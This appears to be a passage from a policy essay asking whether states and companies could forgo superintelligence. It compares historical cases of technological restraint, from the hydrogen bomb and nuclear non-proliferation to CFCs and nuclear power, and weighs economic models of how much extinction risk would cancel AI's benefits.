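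The two remaining members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test even without inspectors, and the committee believed nobody could be confident in a design without testing it. A secret programme would therefore probably be detected before it produced a reliable weapon. Each side would keep its atomic bombs, so it could retaliate if the other cheated. A ban on superintelligence that permitted narrower AI would work similarly, but cheating would be harder to detect, because training a dangerous system need not produce anything as obvious as a nuclear explosion.

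The arguments for building the hydrogen bomb were mostly about what the enemy might do. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the same case in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, calling it unwise to renounce unilaterally any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. Both arguments hold even if the hydrogen bomb is neither decisive nor much better than a large atomic arsenal, because they assume only that coming second might be dangerous.

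Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until governments agreed on a satisfactory plan for controlling atomic energy (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). An official paper quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* raised the question of whether a programme to test the bomb's feasibility would prejudge more fundamental decisions. The scientists had already warned that the only way to explore the weapon was to develop and explode it. Companies trying to find out whether superintelligence is possible face the same difficulty, since the conclusive experiment would be to build it.

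The American government did not offer Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, and the Soviet Union might well have refused it or cheated. A Soviet group that included Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a smaller device that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it exploded a much more powerful type.

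York nevertheless concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. His judgement is compatible with Sakharov's, because the United States might have been safe with its atomic arsenal even if its restraint had not changed Soviet policy. If so, the United States refused to give up a weapon that added little to its security, even though it had a good substitute. According to premise 3, past restraint succeeded only where states gave up little. The hydrogen bomb suggests that states can refuse to give up even a little when a rival may go ahead, which makes the prospects for restraint worse than the premise alone implies.

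However, governments wanted only so much destructive power. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, later planned one with a yield of 10 billion tons of TNT, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. An ordinary hydrogen bomb could already destroy a city, so governments had little reason to build one thousands of times larger.

### States that could have built the bomb and did not

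In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Researchers count between 31 and 38 states that pursued or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most abandoned it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them. The other members promised not to build any and to admit international inspectors, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague commitment to eventual disarmament.

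Sweden was one of the most capable countries to forgo nuclear weapons. In the 1950s its military commanders wanted small nuclear weapons to use against a Soviet invasion, and Swedish engineers designed reactors that could have produced the plutonium. But the bombs would have taken money from conventional forces and made Sweden a more likely target for a nuclear attack, and many of the governing party's voters opposed them. Sweden belonged to no alliance, though its leaders had reason to think the United States would not let the Soviet Union conquer it. They let the programme lapse in the 1960s and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

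South Korea had a formal alliance with the United States, but tried to build a bomb when it began to doubt its ally. President Park Chung-hee started a secret programme after Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in 1971. When American officials discovered it, they warned that a bomb would endanger the alliance and American help with South Korea's civilian reactors. They also pressed France not to sell Park a plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French deal soon afterwards. Park evidently valued the programme, but American pressure had made keeping it worse for South Korea than giving it up.

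Taiwan's government had an even stronger reason to want a bomb, and began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American pressure stopped the work in the 1970s, but it resumed. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and American officials then made Taiwan close the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. The United States had by then ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, but Taiwan still depended on American weapons and civilian nuclear fuel. Washington could therefore compel it to stop without promising to defend it.

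South Africa remains the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, but it did so when it no longer had much use for them. It built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, while its racial policies isolated it and tens of thousands of Cuban troops were fighting in Angola. Its leaders hoped that revealing the bombs in a crisis would force Western governments to help them. By 1989 the Cubans were leaving and the Cold War was ending, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to restore relations with the West. He may also have wanted to keep the weapons from a future black-majority government. South Africa dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and let inspectors check its records.

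These cases make premise 3 less discouraging. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes because a more powerful country could reward them for stopping and punish them for continuing, not because they had lost interest. Their decisions depended on whether stopping would leave them better off than continuing, and other governments could change that. Inspections then made their promises easier for neighbours to believe, although American intelligence and a defector did more than inspectors to expose Taiwan's programme.

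But this kind of restraint depended on another country keeping the weapon. An ally that gives up superintelligence because the United States promises to defend it with an American system has not helped create a world without superintelligence. If the leading powers all abstained, however, they could put similar pressure on smaller countries, particularly those that depend on them for advanced chips.

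Promises and pressure also fail. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later, despite sanctions and threats. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory, which it had never fully controlled. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Governments that remember this will want firmer guarantees before they give up something they think could protect them.

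### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The worry was that such defences could make a first strike more tempting, though the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had objected in 1967 that defensive weapons save lives. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 500 perfect interceptors. If the first country attacks with everything, 500 warheads get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 800 warheads, its interceptors can stop the remaining 200. The defences are therefore most useful to a country that has already attacked, so in a crisis both sides might feel safer striking first.

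The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. Each side already had more than 1,500 long-range missiles, so the permitted interceptors could not have stopped a full retaliation. Both governments could check compliance by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The radars that guided interceptors were huge and took years to build, so a country preparing to exceed the limits would have given its rival plenty of warning.

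Limiting missile defence is the strongest case of rivals giving up something that might have helped one of them win a nuclear war. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because few experts thought a nationwide shield would work. American officials expected the Soviet Union to defeat one by adding warheads, which would cost less than American interceptors. The US Senate almost refused to fund the American system in 1969. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months.

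The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw, saying the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. The Cold War was over and Russia was much weaker, so Washington had less reason to fear a Soviet-style race in missiles and defences. Moscow responded by abandoning a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on its land-based missiles, and later developed new weapons meant to evade American defences. The United States has since deployed only a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger shield that would also protect against attacks by major powers.

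Both signatories wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but either could legally leave when it no longer suited them. A superintelligence ban with a similar exit clause could fail the same way if one country became much stronger or thought the technology had become safer. Removing the clause would not solve the problem, because a powerful government could still leave.

### Parity, verification and the value of more weapons

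Great powers have accepted strict limits on their nuclear forces mostly when they were roughly equal and could check on each other. In 1946 they were unequal, and only foreign inspectors could have done the checking. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, and satellites could count launchers without anyone entering the country. The preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study issued after the 1972 agreements, presented the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that equal conventional and nuclear forces might have made a bargain possible in 1946, though they count this among several very distant possibilities.

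Some treaties do not fit this pattern. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the American arsenal was several times larger than the Soviet one. The ban allowed underground tests, so all three could keep developing weapons. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections. In both cases the parties gave up little, which suggests that equality and verification matter most when the sacrifice is large.

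There are also too few cases to support a firm rule. Nearly all involve the same two rivals during one long confrontation, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early attempts at control amount to a single observation. Equality may not have been the deciding factor in 1972, because by then each side had a secure second strike and more missiles added little to its safety. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at this point and see no obvious equivalent for AI. If more capable AI kept bringing large military gains, two equally matched rivals could still find it hard to stop.

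Rivals that all lack superintelligence could agree to stay that way without an arms race first, provided that none was so close to building it that it would give up much more than the others by stopping. They would still need a way to verify the agreement. Fermi and Rabi thought they had found one for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman's government never tested whether the Soviet Union would accept it.

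## Civilian technologies held back despite large economic value

Superintelligence would have civilian as well as military uses, so past restraint on weapons isn't enough to show whether people would be willing to give it up. Some of the civilian technologies that people have held back might have been worth trillions of dollars. This seems to count against premise 3, which says that past restraint succeeded only where people gave up little value. How much it does so depends largely on how researchers estimated these values and who would have received the money.

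### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, collects "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones and work out how much value people gave up and why. Jeffrey Heninger finished three case studies in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists his order-of-magnitude estimates of the value given up: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, $1 trillion to $10 trillion for faster COVID-19 vaccine trials, and $1 billion to $10 billion a year for nuclear power.

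Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has a longer and looser list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. His ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to AGI are subjective. Some cases are delays that involved no restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he mentions that weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it, and that English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Others are projects that governments dropped, such as OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network, and an American scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit.

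Maas thinks his list is probably too short, because abandoned projects leave few records and people remember the weapons that somebody did build. He also thinks that when a state drops a technology because of its risks or public pressure, later observers tend to assume the reason was that it would never have worked. That can happen, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a technology's practical problems. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, yet the batteries of the time were heavy and soon ran down. Nuclear-powered aircraft, also on his list, were expensive as well as dangerous. Projects like these provide little evidence about premise 3 until someone estimates what they would have been worth, so Heninger's three cases are more useful.

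### Geoengineering

In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger examines a form of geoengineering that would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the cost of side effects such as weaker solar power at about $100 billion or less. The spraying would prevent most of the damage from climate change, which Heninger expects to reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

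Heninger's estimate is probably too generous, since the particles would not stop the oceans becoming more acidic and would disrupt rainfall, as Skeptical Science points out. The bigger problem is that the particles would work within months or years, so a government that started spraying in the 2040s could still collect the benefits Heninger expects at mid-century. His colleague Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is not surprised that nobody has started yet, because warming is not yet very costly. Most of the trillions in benefits are therefore still available, and so far people have mainly given up research.

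Scientists and governments have largely held back from geoengineering. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers have tried to run two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Governments are unwilling to use the technology without better evidence that it is safe, and scientists cannot get that evidence without experiments.

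A single country would also gain much less than the world. Heninger infers that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year, based on what such countries already spend on climate policy and expect to get from it. The five biggest spenders on AI infrastructure plan to invest more than $10 billion every week in 2026. Oil companies would gain little after costs, and a coastal city could protect itself at least as cheaply with dykes.

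The temptation to use geoengineering will grow as the planet warms. Advocates increasingly present it as an emergency remedy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Opponents are organizing too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many American state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate it. Nobody knows yet whether restraint would last through a run of disastrous harvests.

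### Vaccine trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need fewer people and only about two months. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to set up such studies in 2020 and 2021. Although 38,000 people had volunteered, no government used challenge trials to speed up the vaccines (Slow Boring, *The case for vaccine challenge trials*).

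In AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023), Heninger takes an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and spreads it evenly over 25 months. The ordinary trials took four months from July 2020. Challenge trials might have saved two of those months, worth $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion to the United States, or roughly $3 trillion to $7 trillion worldwide after he multiplies by four. He also considers a scenario he calls very speculative, in which researchers skipped all the preparation in March 2020 and exposed volunteers to people who were already ill. That might have saved six months and $10 trillion to $21 trillion worldwide.

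Even the two-month version is doubtful. It assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but Heninger also writes that preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, or eight months at best. If researchers had started in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation would have lasted until September. A two-month trial would then have ended in November, about when the ordinary trials did.

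According to Wiecek in *pandemic clinical trials*, the timeline did not depend on results about whether the vaccines worked. In October 2020 the American drug regulator told companies to collect two months of safety data on half their participants. A separate safety trial could have produced these data sooner, and Heninger assumes that somebody would have run one. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another estimate, that between one and eight months could have been saved. The delay may have cost the world anywhere from almost nothing to trillions of dollars.

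Either way, the vaccine makers would have kept very little of the gain. Wiecek puts the social value of a dose in 2020 at 100 to 1,000 times its price. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions of dollars more by finishing two months earlier, though Korzekwa doubts it, because demand for vaccines was not changing that fast. The ethics boards that review medical research had even less reason to hurry, since people blame them when a trial goes wrong but seldom credit them when one goes well. Still, researchers never gave up challenge trials. They have run them for dozens of diseases, and eventually ran one for COVID-19 after regulators had approved several vaccines.

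### Nuclear power

The sums for nuclear power are smaller but easier to believe. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. In his nuclear case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger supposes that reactors replace coal for a fifth of that and produce each megawatt-hour for $20 less:

4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion a year

The $20 is his guess at what different regulation could achieve, based partly on South Korea building reactors for a quarter of the American cost. Some of that gap may come from South Korean builders' experience rather than regulation. Replacing gas instead of coal would save almost nothing directly. Including damage to climate and health, he puts the annual American loss at tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths. This is more than the range in AI Impacts' own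 summary.

Germany gave up nuclear power more openly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution, and saved $0.2 billion by avoiding waste and accidents. Italy shut its four reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster. In 2008 a pro-nuclear government put the cost of the shutdown at over €50 billion. In 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected its plan for new reactors.

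Italy comes close to refuting premise 3. Its voters deliberately rejected nuclear power, a technology that worked, and have gone without it for more than 35 years. But €50 billion over two decades is only about 0.1 or 0.2 per cent of Italy's output, and Italians could burn gas or import electricity, some of it from French reactors. France still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, so humanity as a whole has not given up the technology.

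Restraint on nuclear power has also weakened where one rich customer wants the electricity. C3 News Magazine reports that Constellation Energy agreed to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, and sell all of the reactor's electricity to Microsoft. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the push to build AI is undermining nuclear regulation.

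Restraint made nuclear power less attractive and therefore easier to resist, which is more encouraging for a ban on superintelligence. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because regulators kept tightening the rules, sometimes during construction. Korzekwa points out that companies that build few reactors also do not learn to build them cheaply. A ban on superintelligence might likewise slow the fall in costs that worries Bostrom, by stopping developers from practising, though chips would presumably keep improving for other uses.

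### Germline editing and ozone-depleting chemicals

Human germline editing means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that future generations inherit the change. Biologists had already shown some restraint at the Asilomar conference in 1975, where they agreed on voluntary limits for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as evidence that scientists may restrain themselves when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. Asilomar was closer to a pause than to giving up the technology, because biologists relaxed the limits as they grew more confident that the work was safe.

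The restraint on germline editing has gone further. Dozens of countries forbid it, and most scientists in the field consider it irresponsible to try. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. No good estimate of the value forgone exists, and AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that it has not investigated. The value forgone is probably small for now, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead.

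Human cloning is a similar case. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* quotes Richard Seed, who said in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he did not. No one is known to have cloned a human since. This is evidence against the view that every possible technology will be developed, although there was little demand for cloned children.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were far more useful. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and every country has since joined. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported the treaty once it expected to profit from the substitutes. American officials estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion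 and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and scientists can detect illegal production by sampling the air.

Governments gave up little here, so the case fits premise 3, but it also suggests how a ban on superintelligence might gain business support. A company that expected to lead in the narrower AI still allowed under a ban could want the ban for the same reason DuPont wanted the treaty.

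### Fossil fuels

Restraint has been much less successful with fossil fuels, although governments have known about the danger for decades. They signed a UN convention on climate change in 1992, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. People burn about 100 million barrels of oil a day. At an assumed price of $70 a barrel, that brings in about $2.6 trillion a year, which is within the range Heninger gives for geoengineering. But oil companies and oil-producing states receive this money directly and immediately. Heninger notes that some companies have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on climate denial to protect annual profits of $10 billion to $25 billion.

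Countries have cut back on valuable technologies where they had good substitutes. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after replacing coal with gas and wind.

Superintelligence should be easier to forgo than fossil fuels, at least until AI companies come close to building it, because nobody depends on it yet. Billions of people already depend on fossil fuels for heat and transport, so giving them up means losing something familiar.

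| Technology | Value forgone | Who would have kept it | Rivalry between states | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly still available | The whole world; about $10 billion a year for one large country | Little so far | Cutting emissions; dykes | No large-scale use since scientists proposed it in 1974 |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | $1–10 trillion once, possibly far less | Mostly the public; perhaps billions for a vaccine maker | Some, for prestige | Ordinary trials | Months |
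| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries | Power companies and their customers; the public, through cleaner air | Little | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Over 35 years in Italy; France never stopped |
| Human germline editing | Unknown, probably small so far | Clinics and parents | Little so far | Embryo screening | Decades in some countries, with a known breach in 2018 |
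| CFCs | About $21 billion for the United States | Chemical companies and their customers | Commercial | Good, often from the same companies | Since 1987, almost worldwide |
| Fossil fuels | Trillions of dollars a year, if people gave them up | Companies, producing states and consumers | Strong | Good for some uses | No lasting restraint worldwide |

### Who would have kept the value

Some of the technologies people have held back were worth trillions in total, but no single actor could have kept more than a small part of that value. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that AI Impacts has found strong resistance to temptation, and he cannot tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Premise 3 is therefore doubtful if "gave up little" refers to humanity, but much more plausible if it refers to whoever made the decision.

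A technology can still be held back when companies could capture its value as profit. Germany closed its nuclear reactors even though their owners stood to lose tens of billions of euros in profit. American seed companies wanted to sell genetically modified crops in Europe, but by 1999 public opposition had stopped new approvals there. In both cases the companies would have kept the money, but governments made the decision, and ministers were more worried about voters. Ethics boards could likewise delay vaccine trials partly because they had no share in the profits. Many oil-producing states, by contrast, own the oil and depend on the revenue.

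So restraint seems easier when the people who decide are not the people who gain. Korzekwa thinks bodies like ethics boards are worth considering for AI safety, and a regulator with no stake in AI could probably resist much commercial pressure. But he expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A president who expected superintelligence to bring tax revenue and power over rivals would be in the position of an oil state, not an ethics board. That president might also fear a rival's superintelligence, whereas Italy could give up reactors without fearing that France would use its own to dominate Italy.

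The amounts differ too. Even $10 trillion a year is less than a sixtieth of the gain that Russell imagines from general-purpose AI.

### Harm that would reach the developer

AI Impacts chose cases in which the harm would have fallen on others, so something other than self-interest had to stop the people who stood to gain. Losing control of a superintelligence would also harm its developer. A company that expected its system to kill its staff and their families would have a selfish reason to stop, so in that respect superintelligence should be easier to give up than the technologies AI Impacts studied. The American decision on CFCs modestly supports this, because the country was protecting its own citizens from cancer.

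The danger gives a developer a selfish reason to stop only if the developer believes in it. AI Impacts also counts risks that the decision-maker does not believe in, and a developer who thinks its system is safe has no stronger selfish reason to stop than an oil company has. A developer who does believe in the danger has a better reason than an oil executive. Stopping one superintelligence project might remove much of the danger, unless a rival built the system instead, while one oil company pumping less would barely change the climate.

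### Selection bias

AI Impacts looked for successful restraint, and Maas collected cases of delay and abandonment. Neither shows how often restraint succeeds, because neither counted the technologies that people tried and failed to hold back, or never tried to hold back. For example, 160 successes would be impressive out of 200 serious attempts, but out of 5,000 they would suggest that restraint nearly always fails. Maas may be right that many more cases have gone unrecorded, but finding them would help only if somebody had given up something valuable. Abandoned projects that would have lost money anyway are probably easier to find.

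The cases are also too recent to show that people would give up a valuable technology permanently. Scientists proposed geoengineering about fifty years ago, and most of the other restraints are more recent.

Many of these cases were only partial successes, and partial success may not help much with superintelligence. Korzekwa observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so Italy reduced the danger by giving up nuclear power even though France kept its reactors. With superintelligence, one country that went ahead might cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

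## How much risk of catastrophe would cancel the gain

A developer that believes superintelligence might kill everyone still has to decide how much risk is too much. Premise 4 holds that the perceived risk does not cancel the payoff. The simplest test is to imagine a decision-maker who has no rivals, wants what is best for everyone, and can either build superintelligence or forgo it. If the danger outweighs the gain even for this decision-maker, the case for building has to rest on rivalry or private interest.

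### Why extra wealth counts for less and less

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and often write it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where u is how good a year of life is, c is what a person consumes in it, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū sets how much better than that it is to be alive.

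The answer depends on whether γ is above 1. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, without limit. If γ is 2, it becomes ū − 1/c. The first doubling then closes half the gap between the value of a person's present life and the ceiling ū, and each further doubling closes half of what remains, so no amount of consumption can take anyone past the ceiling. A person who is already comfortable would therefore gain little from more money but lose almost everything in an extinction. Russell's figure of $13.5 quadrillion leaves this out because it gives every dollar of the gain equal weight.

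### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones built the best-known model of the choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g for every year that it runs, but each year also has a chance δ of ending humanity. It is worth running for another year as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. The size of the population drops out, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6.

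Suppose g is 10 per cent, a deliberately generous figure, and δ is 1 per cent, which Jones admits he made up. The AI should then run until v has risen from 6 to 10. With γ at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold for v to reach 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ at 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, so the AI should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, nobody should switch the AI on, because 2 per cent times 6 is 12 per cent, which is more than g.

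Jones's second model fits superintelligence better, because the whole risk comes at the moment of launch. Take γ as 2 and call today's American consumption 1. Utility today is then 6, and the ceiling is 7. Jones discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, half of it for mortality and half for impatience (after allowing for births). A life at the ceiling is therefore worth 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people approach the ceiling slowly, which costs them 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02), or 25. With AI, it grows by 10 per cent a year and they get there sooner:

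Without AI: 350 − 25 = 325

With AI: 350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 342

If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × 342 is more than 325, so p must be below 4.9 per cent. Even unlimited consumption from the first day would be worth only 350 and justify a risk of up to 7.1 per cent.

Suppose AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent, a successful launch is worth about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. The risk rises this much because a longer life gives people more years near the ceiling, while extra money only moves them a little closer to it. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both affect how long people live.

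| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

These are the highest one-off risks of extinction that Jones's planner should accept. They compare AI with a world that goes on much as before, but a ban on superintelligence might still leave people with very capable narrower AI. If narrower AI could halve mortality too, and superintelligence added only faster growth, the same calculation would lower the acceptable risk from 29 per cent to about 4 per cent. Whether longer life justifies a large gamble therefore depends on whether people could get it more safely.

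### A far stricter threshold

Growiec and Prettner put the acceptable risk much lower. They compare growth of 1.75 per cent a year with growth of 30 per cent in an economy that AI runs without human decisions, setting γ at 1.5 and the discount rate at 3 per cent. On these assumptions, they find that a planner acting for everyone should build such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If extinction were certain to come eventually, it would have to be at least 196 years away to justify building the AI. If the danger kept growing as people became richer, the planner should never build it.

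Their threshold is so low because they put a far higher value on life than Jones does. Their γ lies between the values in his table, which alone would suggest a threshold of at least several per cent. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. For an American consuming $40,000 a year, bare survival would then cost less than a dollar a year. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, which is far more than people's behaviour suggests. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's paper, the same formula gives a threshold of about 16 per cent.

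So the 0.28 per cent figure itself deserves little weight. A better reason to be stricter than Jones is that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones concedes that many people would see a difference, and that this could justify lower thresholds. One explanation, which Growiec and Prettner suggest, is that people who risk their own lives can still leave children behind, which extinction rules out.

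In both models, faster growth adds little once γ is above 1. Raising growth from 10 to 40 per cent a year lifts Growiec and Prettner's threshold only from 0.18 to 0.30 per cent. With γ at 1 and growth at 30 per cent, the threshold would be 45 per cent. They prefer a γ above 1 because most studies of how people treat risks to their income find that it is. They acknowledge that such studies may not show how people feel about extinction.

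They also ask how much people should pay for safety if nobody can stop the technology. They set γ at 1, which makes the planner keener on growth and less worried about extinction. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, another 1 per cent chance 50 years later. The planner should still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove both dangers. At 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, it should give up about 25 per cent.

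In an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, people who gave up a quarter of their consumption would be only about a year behind where they would have been. A one-year pause that made the technology safe would be worth roughly the same sacrifice. Nobody knows whether a year, or any amount of money, would be enough to make it safe.

### The case for taking a large risk

Bostrom makes longer life the centre of the argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then lengthens the average life as long as

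(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97 per cent. Even if people gained only 20 extra years, they would live longer on average at any risk below a third.

The 97 per cent figure comes from valuing a year in the distant future as highly as next year. If future years are discounted at 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's formulas make the 40 years worth about 18 and the 1,400 worth about 33. The acceptable risk then falls to 44 per cent, which is still a huge gamble, although he would accept more risk if life after superintelligence were also better. He also notes that an AI might escape control without killing everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of losing control than of extinction.

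Bostrom's calculation deliberately counts only people who already exist. A launch that was certain to kill nine people in ten, but gave the survivors 1,400 years each, would also pass his simplest test, since it would raise the average to 140 years. Few people would accept that. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing the risk of extinction, but set it aside and may never do it. Readers objected that people also want the world to continue after them, and he replied in the discussion under the paper that he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct.

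Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer inadequate. He criticizes Bostrom for publishing the case for speed first and leaving future generations until later. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people misjudge their own interests, but Haggstrom regards overriding them for that reason as paternalism. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

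Even if the expected gain outweighs the risk of catastrophe, building superintelligence would impose that risk on people who had not agreed to it. A surgeon may be right that an operation would lengthen a patient's life and still have no right to perform it without asking. But a ban would also impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it, such as patients who would die before anyone found a cure without superintelligence. A majority vote would settle who decides, but some people would still bear a risk they had not agreed to.

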